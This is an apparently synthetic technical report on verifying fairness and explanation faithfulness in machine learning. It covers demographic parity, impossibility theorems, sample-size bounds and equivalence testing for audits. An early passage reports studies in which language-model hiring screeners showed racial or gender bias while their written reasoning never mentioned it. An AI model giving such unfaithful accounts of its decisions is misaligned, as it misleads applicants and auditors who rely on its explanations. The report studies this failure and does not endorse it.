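# Approximate and probabilistic verification of fairness and interpretability in machine learning systems

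## What is checked, and why only approximately

Verifying a program means establishing that it has a stated property. When nobody can establish the property outright, approximate and probabilistic verification shows that it holds within some margin, with a small stated chance of error, or both. This is usually the most that anyone can show for machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data instead of rules that a person wrote. This report covers fairness properties, which concern how a model's decisions affect different people, and interpretability properties, which concern whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is accurate.

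When a model screens job applicants, an employer, a regulator or a rejected applicant may want to know whether it treats groups alike (fairness) and whether its stated reason for a rejection is the real one (interpretability). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fairness by using fourteen large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt) as hiring screeners. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The gap in callback rates ranged from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, for a 2023 model, to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, for a 2024 model.

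In Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias in their decisions. Once the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or sexes, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks looked closely at the 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal flipped one model's decision, and found no mention there either.

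### Fairness properties

A protected group consists of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not turn. Write A for the group a person belongs to and Ŷ = 1 for the favourable decision, here a job offer or an interview. Demographic parity holds when the rate of favourable decisions, the selection rate, is the same in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

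In practice a verifier allows some departure from equality, and whether a program passes can depend on whether that departure is measured as a ratio or a difference. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) includes a small program that offers a job to anyone whose college ranks fifth or better, or who has more than five years of experience. Sex is not an input. Calculating the selection rates requires a population model, which is an assumed probability distribution of the people the system will assess. Here, college rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for everybody, while experience has a mean of 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5. The program then makes offers to about 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.86, which passes the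 "80% rule", a legal guideline under which the minority rate should be at least 80% of the majority rate. The difference is 13 percentage points, which would exceed a limit of 5 or 10 points.

Demographic parity takes no account of merit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that an employer could select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still satisfy it, so long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice, when the training data contain few members of one group. Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only people who merit the favourable decision. With Y = 1 for merit, it requires

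Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

A perfectly accurate model always satisfies this condition, but it violates demographic parity whenever the proportion of people recorded as qualified differs between the groups. To check the condition, the verifier must know Y, but an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Individual fairness does not use groups and instead requires that people who are alike in relevant respects get the same or similar decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) states this as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y. Here d measures how different x and y are for the task, M(x) is the probability distribution over decisions for x, and D measures the distance between two such distributions. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of D, the chances of an offer for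 two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 0.1. This condition is demanding, as the hiring program shows. An applicant from a low-ranked college is certain to get an offer with 5.1 years of experience and has no chance with 4.9, so the program violates individual fairness unless d puts these two people at the maximum distance of 1. Fairness criteria can also conflict, so a verifier needs a specific criterion before it measures anything.

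### Properties of explanations

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A system trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. They conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

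Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, define an "unverbalized bias" in a language model by two conditions a verifier can measure. Adding or removing some feature of the input must shift the model's yes-or-no decisions by a statistically significant amount, and the model's written reasoning must cite that feature as a justification in no more than a set share (30% in the paper) of the cases where the decision flipped.

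For explanations that cite input features, the central property is sufficiency. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing their values keeps the decision unchanged, whatever values the other features take. If an applicant to the hiring program has eight years of experience and attended a college ranked 30th, experience alone is a sufficient reason for the offer. For a rejected applicant with three years of experience and the same college, experience alone is not sufficient, because a college in the top five would have reversed the decision. But only about 2.3% of applicants in the population model attended such a college. Fixing experience therefore keeps the decision unchanged with at least 95% probability, which makes it a probabilistic sufficient reason at the 95% level.

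*Why Not? (2026)*, which deals with explanations of automated mission plans, defines an explanation as minimal when no proper subset of the constraints it cites would be sufficient. The same definition works for features. For the eight-year applicant, an explanation that cites both experience and college is sufficient but not minimal.

For Jacovi and Goldberg, stability means that similar inputs with similar decisions get similar explanations. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions (2025)* uses a narrower version, which keeps the explanation fixed and measures how often the prediction stays the same when a few features outside the explanation are unmasked.

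### Why exact verification is usually out of reach

The most basic obstacle is that the verifier has only samples of the population. Ghosh, in *Interpretability and Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes measuring a classifier's bias on one dataset, which is simple arithmetic, from verifying it over the distribution of inputs. The past applicants in a file are a sample of those who might have applied, and another sample would have given slightly different rates, so sampling alone cannot show that two rates are exactly equal. Explanations are hard to verify for a similar reason. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that one counterexample disproves stability, while proving it might require checking the entire input space.

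A verifier with the model's full code and an agreed population model can avoid sampling error, but exact computation may take too long. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible applicants. Bastani and colleagues note that finding an input on which a model misbehaves is an optimisation problem, whereas checking fairness requires counting how much of the population gets each decision, and exact counting is in general harder. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many problems in fairness auditing and explanation are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features (2026)* places two exact fairness tests within the third and fourth levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly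 broad problem classes that starts with NP and its complement, co-NP. Those levels are upper limits, so the tests may be easier. Worst cases are also a poor guide to practice. Vidal and Ferry report that one important family of solvers has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Exact answers can be computed for small or well-structured models.

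Even an exact answer would concern the formal property, which only stands in for what people care about. Dwork and colleagues concede that the distance d will most likely be society's current best approximation to the truth. Faithfulness has the same weakness. Sufficiency, a common measure of faithfulness, is how far the model's confidence falls when only the cited features remain (a small fall is good). Comprehensiveness, another measure, is how far it falls when the cited features are removed (a large fall is good). Suppose the hiring program makes an offer to someone with eight years of experience and a college ranked third, and the explanation cites experience. With experience alone the offer stands, so the explanation is perfect on sufficiency. Without experience the offer also stands, because of the college, so the same explanation scores zero on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček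 and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified": the word leaves open what the explanation claims, and only how people use the explanation can settle that. More data or computing power would not resolve this ambiguity.

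### The four parts of a partial guarantee

A certificate is a verifier's statement that a property holds. To have a definite meaning, it must specify the population or region of inputs it covers, the model access it assumes, a tolerance, and an error probability. The tolerance is the largest departure from the ideal that still counts as meeting the property. The error probability is the chance, over the random sample, that the verdict or interval is wrong.

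| Part | A claim about selection rates | A claim about an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Rates for men and women differ by at most 5 points | The decision changes in at most 5% of variations of the other features |
| Error probability | 5%, over the random draw of applicants | 5%, over the random draw of variations |
| Population or region | This employer's applicants in 2026 | One applicant, with the other features following the population model |
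| Access | The model's decision on each application, and each applicant's sex | The model's decision on altered copies of one application |

Readers most easily overlook the population model. Bastani and colleagues compare it to a precondition in ordinary program verification, where the conclusion holds if the assumption does. If the women who apply next year have 15 years of experience on average, the 13-point gap in the hiring program disappears even though the program hasn't changed.

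Verifiers' access to a model ranges from black-box, where they can only submit inputs and read outputs, to white-box, where they can inspect its internal structure. Sampling needs only black-box access, but most proofs need white-box access, which an outside auditor may not get.

### Tests, probabilistic guarantees and proofs

A test runs the model on some cases and compares the results with what the property requires. One failure can be conclusive. For example, a single variation that flips the decision shows that a proposed reason is not sufficient. A pass covers only the cases tried. Statistical significance tests add a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed gap would be if the true gap were zero. But a large p-value puts no upper bound on the true gap, and small samples often produce large p-values. Bastani and colleagues criticise an earlier fairness-testing tool because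 its p-values are accurate only in the limit of large samples and it did not correct for testing many hypotheses at once.

A probabilistic guarantee comes with an explicit bound at a finite sample size. In the form that Bastani and colleagues use, the verifier's verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − Δ, and in their largest experiment Δ is 10⁻¹⁰. They describe Δ as the chance that a program that passed is in fact unfair. Strictly, Δ is an upper bound on how often the verifier would give a wrong verdict over repeated random samples. A verifier is sound if it never passes a model that lacks the property, and probabilistically sound if it passes such a model only with a stated small probability.

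A proof covers every input in its region and has no error probability. *FAME (2026)* describes how this works for sufficient reasons in neural networks. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is a permitted change to the features outside the explanation that alters the decision. The explanation is valid if none exists. Exact solvers can settle every question of this kind, given enough time. Faster methods compute outer bounds on the network's possible outputs. These methods are sound because the network satisfies the property whenever the bounds do. If the bounds are too loose, the result is inconclusive, although the explanation may be valid. Verification by proof can therefore be approximate too, because it can leave some true properties unproved. A proof about selection rates also assumes a population model and doesn't show that the model is correct.

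### How many cases it takes to know one rate

Suppose an auditor draws n applicants at random from one group and runs the model on each. Let p be the true selection rate in that group and p̂ the rate in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof uses the fact that, for any s > 0, the chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most exp(−snε) times the average value of exp(s × (number selected − np)). Because the applicants are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per applicant. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), since every result lies between 0 and 1. The resulting bound, exp(−snε + ns²/8), is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, and adding the two gives the 2 in front.

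To get a sample size, set the right-hand side equal to the error probability δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, which rounds up to 738 cases. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra cases than tightening the tolerance. Cutting the error probability from 5% to one in ten billion raises n to 4,744, while cutting the tolerance from 5 points to 1 raises it to 18,445. These figures are for one group, and comparing two groups requires a sample from each. The formula doesn't include the size of the population or the complexity of the model, so sampling works as well on a large neural network as on the hiring program.

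The inequality assumes that the cases are independent random draws from the population in the claim, that each result lies between known limits (here 0 and 1), that the auditor chose n beforehand instead of stopping once the results looked good, and that the model stays the same throughout. It holds regardless of the model's other properties and the true rate. Independence is easy to lose. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs of profiles for each job posting. Because pairs that share a posting tend to have similar outcomes, Gao and colleagues treated the 6,006 postings, not the 24,024 pairs, as the independent units when calculating their margins of error.

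The same arithmetic applies to explanations. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* estimates its stability rate from random choices of which extra features to reveal, and the number of draws needed depends only on the tolerance and the error probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 draws again give the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The auditor generates these draws by computer, so it is easy to make them independent, which is seldom the case with a file of past applicants.

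## Stating the claim, the tolerance and the burden of proof

A verdict on a model depends partly on which property the auditor checks, how they measure departures from it, how large a departure they accept, and which people and labels they use. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) requires auditors to settle all of these before seeing any data. An auditor who picks the test or the margin after seeing the results can no longer rely on the stated error probability.

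### Choosing the property, the measure and the data

Huang and Hooker's data show how much the choice of property matters. For one standard driver, quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois averaged $482 a year in areas where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Demographic parity in prices would count the whole $126 gap. Huang and Hooker instead test conditional demographic parity, which compares areas after adjusting for factors that may legitimately affect the price. They adjust for the state's figures for claims costs and for whether the area is in Chicago, which leaves a gap of between $34 and $158 a year, depending on the insurer. Someone who thinks living in Chicago doesn't justify a higher premium would leave out that adjustment and get different figures.

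A difference and a ratio can disagree, as they did for the hiring program, often most sharply when selection is rare. Suppose a model selects 2% of one group and 1% of another. The difference is 1 point, which passes almost any limit, but the ratio is 0.5, which fails the 80% rule. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The rejection rates are 98% and 99%, so their ratio is 0.99, while the difference is still 1 point. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses a ratio of the two groups' average losses and notes that the absolute difference is more common. Huang and Hooker require a firm to pass on both measures. They put the ratio on a logarithmic scale, where a tolerance of 0.80 becomes a band from −0.223 to +0.223, so the result doesn't depend on which group's figure is the numerator.

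One reason to allow a tolerance is to preserve accuracy. In simulations of models that predict a number, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) found that removing almost half of the gap between two groups reduced accuracy by only about a quarter as much as requiring exact parity. This supports having some tolerance but doesn't determine how large it should be.

The claim should define its population and labels with the same care. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) queries a model on a fixed audit pool, so its verdict applies only to that pool. Its check of equal opportunity can use only the cases with Y = 1, and having fewer cases makes the answer less certain. Y is also a recorded label, which may differ from what actually happened. In criminal justice, "reoffending" often means a new arrest, so if police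 arrest one group more readily, Y will include that difference.

### Criteria that cannot all hold at once

Two theorems show that a model usually can't satisfy every reasonable fairness criterion at once, which makes the choice of property more important. Both are relevant to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that the label meant the same thing in both groups, because about the same share of the defendants who received it in each group went on to reoffend.

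Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that when groups reoffend at different rates, Northpointe's criterion forces the kind of imbalance that ProPublica found. Four quantities are involved:

- the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders who don't get one;
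- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with the label who reoffend.

A person who would not reoffend merits the low-risk label, so equal opportunity here means equal false positive rates. In a group of N people, the tool labels Np(1 − FNR) reoffenders and N(1 − p)FPR non-reoffenders as high-risk. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives

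FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which correspond to odds of 1.04 and 0.64. When PPV and FNR are equal, the false positive rate is proportional to these odds, so it has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. For example, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30%, the false positive rates are 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

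In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result about three conditions on scores between 0 and 1. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

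The proof is short. Calibration makes the sum of the scores in a group equal to the number of reoffenders in it. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. Dividing the sum by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

Since x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for both values of p. With base rates of 51% and 39%, x must equal both 1.04(1 − y) and 0.64(1 − y), which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

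Demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness criteria when base rates differ between groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers three properties of a score: demographic parity at every cut-off (the score has the same distribution in both groups), equal error rates at every cut-off (the score has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome), and equal meaning (people with equal scores reoffend at equal rates in both groups). When base rates differ, only a perfect score can have both equal error rates and equal meaning, and only a score that carries no information about the outcome can have both equal error rates and demographic parity. Under the same condition, no score can have both demographic parity and equal meaning.

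They also prove that a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still violate another if the two groups' data differ at all. The violation may not matter, because the criterion may compare features that no decision depends on. Still, the result is a good reason for auditors to certify a named criterion and never "fairness" in general.

### What survives when the criteria are approximate

The exact theorems leave open whether a small tolerance would remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if their three conditions hold within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most

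f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4),

or the average score of reoffenders is at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. For ε = 1%, f is 0.105. The 12-point gap between base rates in Broward County is larger than that, so a tool that met all three conditions there would have to give reoffenders an average score of at least 0.895, far better prediction than anyone expects. For ε = 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out at a gap of 12 points.

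A bound from Matsui Smola and Smola for yes-or-no decisions leads to a similar conclusion. They measure how informative a decision is by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for useless ones. In each group, this difference is at most (ε + ρ)/|p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' base rates, ε is the gap in selection rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. If base rates differ by 12 points and ε and ρ are each allowed to be 1 point, the limit is 0.02/0.12 = 0.17, so the decisions are close to useless. At 5 points each, the limit is 0.83, which would hardly constrain a real tool.

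These bounds rule out some models, but a model they permit may still not exist. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched for such models in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They first counted how many combinations of two groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs satisfy Chouldechova's equation, using a grid of whole percentages. The count rose from 3,640 under exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

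They then tested real datasets, using a solver to look for a list of people to select that met all three criteria without lowering the PPV. For predicting employment in New York, where base rates ran from about 42% to 50% across racial groups, the solver found such a list at every length. For one outcome of a Ukrainian school examination, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, it found none at any length. The successes show that a suitable set of decisions exists, but training might never find it, because the solver knew everyone's true outcome and a model in use does not.

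Applying calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them can also ease the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who take this approach and give conditions under which such scores exist. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the theorems for yes-or-no outcomes need not hold for predictions of a quantity, such as income.

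So an auditor can sometimes require several criteria together, if base rates are close and the tolerances are a few points wide. Otherwise someone has to choose between the criteria, and the theorems give no basis for choosing. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that the choice depends on the setting. Courts might prioritize equal error rates, and employers equal selection rates. The choice has to be made before anyone sees the data, because a provider who can choose afterwards can report whichever criterion the model happens to satisfy.

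### Fair until shown unfair, or the reverse

Suppose a model selects 42% of 200 men and 40% of 200 women, and the tolerance is 5 points. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(0.42 × 0.58/200 + 0.40 × 0.60/200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about −8 to +12 points. It includes zero, so the auditor has not shown that the model treats men and women differently. It also includes gaps well over 5 points, so the auditor has not shown that the gap is tolerable.

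Whether this model passes depends on the null hypothesis, which is what the auditor assumes until the evidence rules it out. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, the model passes unless the auditor can prove otherwise. The provider then has little reason to hand over data, since more evidence can only count against the model. If the auditor presumes that the model does not comply, it fails until the provider supplies enough evidence that it does. Cen and Alur point out that a rule requiring a "statistically significant" audit is ambiguous unless it specifies the null hypothesis, because a test can reject that hypothesis but never confirm it.

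Presuming compliance, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls the optimist's model, is especially lenient towards small groups. In the paper's example, a model is unfair if its accuracy for any group is below 70%, but the auditor declares it unfair only if the upper end of a confidence interval for that accuracy is below 70%. For a group of 1,000, an observed accuracy just under 67% is low enough for the auditor to declare the model unfair. For a group of 20, a model that is right 11 times (55%) still passes, because the same formula gives an upper end of 73%.

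The opposite presumption leads to equivalence testing, which Schuirmann introduced in 1987 for drug regulation, where manufacturers must show that a new version of a drug works like the old one. Huang and Hooker apply it to fairness. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, in either direction. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +5 points or more and one against −5 or less, and passes the model only if both reject. If each test has a 5% error probability, this is equivalent to requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true gap can't be beyond both limits at once, so only one test can wrongly reject. The model fails if the interval lies entirely outside the band. If the interval straddles a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a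 pass.

For the model above, the 90% interval is −6 to +10 points, so the information is insufficient. If the observed rates stay at 42% and 40%, the interval fits inside the band once 1.645 standard errors come to less than 3 points, which requires about 1,450 people per group. The next table shows results for the same 2-point gap as the sample grows.

| People per group | 95% interval (points) | Shown to differ from zero? | 90% interval (points) | Shown to be under 5 points? |
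|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.6 to 11.6 | No | −6.1 to 10.1 | No |
| 2,000 | −1.0 to 5.0 | No | −0.6 to 4.6 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.1 to 3.9 | Yes | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes |

With 5,000 people per group, a test against zero disparity finds a significant gap, while the equivalence test passes the model. Both results are correct because the gap is real but within the tolerance. Anyone who treats "significant" as "unfair" will reject almost every model if the sample is large enough.

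An auditor should plan for more than 1,450 people per group. If the true gap is 2 points, the observed gap will exceed 2 about half the time, and the model will then not pass. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula allows for this, and gives about 3,300 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap is 4 points, the figure rises to about 30,000, because the gap is then 1 point from the limit instead of 3. Models close to the limit need large samples under either presumption.

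When only one direction matters, the auditor can run just one of the two tests, which is called non-inferiority testing. Here it would show that the selection rate for women is less than 5 points below the rate for men, without limiting a gap in women's favour. The same logic applies to explanations. Suppose a verifier wants to show that a proposed reason keeps the decision unchanged in at least 95% of variations, and presumes that it doesn't until shown otherwise. The verifier then needs 59 random variations with no change in the decision, because a reason that falls short of 95% would pass that test with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%.

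In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) keep the presumption of compliance but give the auditor two tests that use the same data and null hypothesis. The first is for formally declaring a violation. In large samples, its chance of a false declaration is at most 5%, reached when the true gap equals the tolerance. The second is for early warning, and it misses fewer real violations but raises more false alarms when the true gap is near the tolerance.

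### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science discuss that preference under the name of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes her example of an emergency room, which accepts "a very high rate of false positives" to miss as few heart attacks as possible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning, in a discussion of a contest to predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make policy less effective, and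 the opposite mistake could harm the people the policies should help.

For an audit, the argument can be put in numbers. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that the true gap is over the tolerance. Passing the model has an expected cost of q times the cost of passing an unfair model. Failing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of failing a fair one. Passing is therefore the cheaper choice when

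q < (cost of failing a fair model) / (sum of the two costs).

Suppose that passing an unfair model does $900,000 of harm to the applicants it wrongly rejects, and that failing a fair one costs the employer $100,000 in retraining and delay. The auditor should then pass the model only if q, the probability that it is unfair, is below 10%. The auditor can't use a p-value as q, because calculating q requires an assumption about which gaps were plausible beforehand. If all gaps were equally plausible, a 2-point gap in a sample of 200 per group gives a q of about 35%. The expected cost is then about $313,000 for passing the model and about $65,000 for failing it, so the auditor should fail it. With the same gap and 1,450 per group, q is about 5%, and the auditor should pass the model.

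If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and the first 200 per group are enough to pass the model. If passing an unfair model is 99 times as costly as failing a fair one, the threshold is 1%, and passing the model takes about 2,900 per group. The usual 5% error probability therefore does not suit all costs. By the same calculation, an auditor with 200 per group should pay no more than $65,000 for a larger sample, since even a perfect answer could save only that much.

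The sum is crude because it treats a gap of 5.1 points as seriously harmful and one of 4.9 as harmless. It also adds harms that fall on different people. Rejected applicants bear most of the harm from a wrong pass and the employer bears the harm from a wrong fail, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision about what to do to people who know the consequences and have the authority to decide. An auditor would then publish the interval of −8 to +12 points and leave the verdict to the regulator. This approach is appealing because an auditor has no special standing to weigh applicants' interests against an employer's.

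Rudner had already answered this move by arguing that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which raises the same question of sufficient evidence. This argument alone is not very convincing, because an error in a reported probability is often less harmful than an error in a verdict. Douglas makes a stronger argument, which is that scientists judge which errors to risk well before the final report, when they choose a method, classify unclear cases and interpret data. Douglas also argues that scientists should have to consider the consequences of their errors, because everyone else does.

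In a fairness audit, those earlier judgments include the criterion, the population, the labels and the factors that count as legitimate. An auditor can meet much of Jeffrey's concern by publishing the interval along with the verdict, so that a regulator who has a different tolerance or weighs errors differently can redo the last step. Redoing the earlier judgments is harder. For example, an interval for the gap in selection rates doesn't measure equal opportunity, and checking that instead would require data on who merited selection.

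## Measuring group disparities in a fixed sample

Once the property and the tolerance are set, comparing two groups requires only four counts: the number of people the model assessed in each group and the number it selected from each.

### From counts to a verdict

Suppose a hiring model selects 12 of 50 women and 16 of 50 men. The selection rates are 24% and 32%, so the difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. The standard error of the difference is √(0.24 × 0.76/50 + 0.32 × 0.68/50) = 0.089, or 8.9 points. The 95% Wald interval for the difference runs from −9.5 to 25.5 points.

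For the ratio, auditors usually work with its logarithm, whose sampling errors are closer to a normal distribution. With sample rates p̂₁ and p̂₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, its standard error is

√((1 − p̂₁)/(n₁p̂₁) + (1 − p̂₂)/(n₂p̂₂)) = 0.325.

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and converting −0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.325 back to ratios gives an interval from 0.40 to 1.42. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same approach works in large samples for any smooth function of the sample's proportions, including the gap in equal opportunity.

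A significance test assumes that the true rates are equal. The best estimate of the shared rate is 28 out of 100, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.28 × 0.72 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.090. Dividing the observed gap by this error gives z = 0.08/0.090 = 0.89. If the true rates were equal, about 37% of samples would show a gap at least this large, so the result is far from significant at the usual 5% level.

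### Why a ratio and a significance test can disagree

The model in this example fails the 80% rule, yet the test finds no evidence of a difference between the groups. In a larger audit, a model can pass the 80% rule even though the test finds evidence of a difference.

| | 12 of 50 against 16 of 50 | 3,600 of 10,000 against 4,000 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (95% interval) | 8 points (−9.5 to 25.5) | 4 points (2.7 to 5.3) |
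| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.75 (0.40 to 1.42) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) |
| z | 0.89 | 5.83 |
| p-value | 0.37 | 0.000000006 |
| 80% rule | Fails | Passes |
| Significant at 5%? | No | Yes |

The ratio measures the size of the gap in the sample, while the z-value measures how poorly chance would explain that gap. For fixed rates, the z-value grows with the square root of the sample size. Rates of 24% and 32% would become significant with about 240 people per group, although the ratio would still be 0.75.

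In the small audit, the failure under the 80% rule is weak evidence of a disparity. If the model had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 13/16 = 0.81, a pass. Even if the true rate were 28% for both sexes, the women's rate would fall below 80% of the men's in about a quarter of samples this size. In the large audit, the two results are compatible because the gap is real but small enough to pass the 80% rule. An equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance would return "insufficient information" even with 20,000 people, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from 2.9 to 5.1 points.

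*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore reports the ratio, a significance test and the group sizes together, and treats ratios near 0.80 with caution. Simulations by Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, suggest that relying on one number is error-prone. A rule based only on the observed gap raised false alarms in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of real problems. A rule based only on the confidence interval raised fewer false alarms (23%) but missed 45% of real problems. Fan and Wang's own rule combines the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a threshold, the width of the interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It cut both error rates to below 5%, but reduced the average loss from its decisions by only 19%, probably because it often postpones a decision. In 38 audits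 of benchmark datasets, the rule based on the gap alone recommended a fix in 32. The combined rule recommended a fix in 8 and collecting more data in 20 of the others.

### When the formulas fail

The Wald interval and the z-test both assume that sampling errors are roughly normal, which is a poor assumption when a group has few selections or few rejections. If a model selects none of 10 women, the formula gives their rate a standard error of zero, as if the auditor knew the rate exactly. Ferrara and colleagues use the Wald formulas only when all four counts (selected and rejected, in each group) are at least 30, which the audit of 100 people doesn't meet. For smaller counts they use a Bayesian method. They start with a flat prior, which favours no particular rates, update it with the data, draw many plausible pairs of rates, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps between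 the paired rates.

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. The auditor keeps the decisions fixed, shuffles the group labels among the people many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, Fisher's exact test calculates this share without any shuffling. For 12 of 50 against 16 of 50, it gives a p-value of 50%, compared with 37% from the z-test. In very small groups, the two tests can disagree about whether a gap is significant. For 0 of 10 against 4 of 10, the z-test gives a p-value of 2.5% and Fisher's test gives 8.7%, so the gap is significant only under the z-test. Shuffling labels makes sense only if the groups are interchangeable, so a permutation test can reject a gap of zero but can't show that a gap is below 5 points.

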